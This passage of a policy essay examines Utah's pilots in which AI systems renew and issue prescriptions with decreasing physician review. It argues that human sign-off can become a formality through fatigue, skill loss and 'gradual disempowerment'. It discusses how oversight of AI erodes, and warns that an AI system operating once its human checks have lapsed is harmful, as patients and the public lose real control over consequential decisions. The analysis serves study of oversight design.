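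The first pilot let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, invoked the principle of "doctor, not device". But physicians were concerned, according to Nolan's (2026) *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*.

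In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue new prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay Nolla Health $4.99, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The AI then chooses from a set of approved treatments that go on the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages:

| Patients | What the doctor does |
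|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Next 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| All later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the AI as prescribing "under physician oversight". The phrase covers all three stages, but the oversight decreases from one to the next. The hundredth patient gets a prescription only if a doctor approves it. The three-hundredth may start using the cream before a doctor looks at the case, and no doctor may ever see the thousandth patient's file.

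The first stage is too short to rule out rare mistakes. If the AI made a harmful error once in every 500 patients, the chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). By the end of the second stage it would be about 70 per cent, assuming that the doctors recognised every error. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with over 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the recommendations were right, especially if the clinicians saw them before forming their own view.

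Public demand for a human did not prevent this pilot, even though most of Verasight's respondents would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. That demand may have influenced the design, which starts with a low-risk condition and full medical approval. Fadul hopes to extend the service to teenagers and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Federal law could still be an obstacle. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules on medical devices.

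It is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake when no doctor signs. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI takes on the signing doctor's responsibility. In another of the state's renewal pilots, the Utah Department of Commerce has kept patients' legal remedies, and anyone who asks for a human review gets one.

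### Keeping the title and losing control

Utah at least announces when its doctors step back, but another institution could keep requiring a doctor's approval for every prescription and let it become a formality. The public might not object, since even a brief review by a judge made an algorithm's decisions seem as fair as a human's in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The demand for a human would then keep doctors nominally in charge while control over the decisions moved to the system.

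This can happen without anyone intending it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how it could happen with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. An agent in a benefits office might search records, write to an applicant, interpret the reply and draft a decision. The person in charge has to follow far more than a single score, and the agent works faster than anyone can read. It also keeps asking for permission to continue, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

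In the longer run, reviewers may lose the ability to do the job themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They recommend building pauses into the agent's work, rotating reviewers before they tire, and maintaining people's skills. Their position paper draws heavily on research into other kinds of automation, so it makes the danger plausible but doesn't establish how quickly those skills fade.

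Managers can lose influence in a similar way. HRD's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* describes "span erosion", in which a manager keeps the title and the right to decide but gets involved only when the system flags a problem. The system then determines which problems the manager hears about.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over those roles one at a time, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if no AI ever seizes power. Votes and laws might not make up for this, because the institutions that no longer need people also influence politics. The forecast is based on incentives, and many things could keep it from coming true, including public resistance.

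But if a human signature is enough to satisfy people who object to automated decisions, their resistance would do little to slow delegation to AI. Winter's concern about courts, that a government would have fewer people to win over, would then apply to other offices too. Suppose a benefits office employs 50 caseworkers, who each decide 20 applications a day, and a government orders them to refuse people who qualify. If most of them object, the order stalls. If a program decides all 1,000 applications and four reviewers approve the results, the government needs to replace only four people.

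### Whether anyone could take the decisions back

Defenders of a formal human role can reply that it makes delegation easier to reverse. If the program starts making serious mistakes, a court or a new minister can tell the four reviewers to examine every case, without first taking back authority from a software company or passing a new law.

This is a real advantage, but legal power to stop a program is of limited use without people who can do its work. The four reviewers could decide perhaps 80 applications a day without the program, if they still knew how. The other 920 would go undecided, leaving a backlog of 18,400 after 20 working days. With families waiting for money, a minister might well switch the faulty program back on. Britain could abandon its exam algorithm within days partly because teachers had already estimated their pupils' grades.

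An office that wanted to keep the decision reversible could have its staff decide some applications every week without seeing the program's output. This would keep them in practice and help the office notice when the program was going wrong. But it would cost more than having staff sign the program's decisions, and people who are content with a signature are unlikely to demand it.

Utah's time limit is another safeguard. Nolla's permission expires on 5 October 2027, and the service can continue after that only if the state approves it again. A reviewer, by contrast, has to step in to stop a program that would otherwise continue. The state also receives monthly reports on how many patients the AI has treated and their outcomes. The state should be able to let the permission lapse fairly easily while the service treats a few hundred people with acne. That would be much harder if hundreds of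 thousands relied on such a service for their blood pressure tablets and their doctors no longer had time to take them back.
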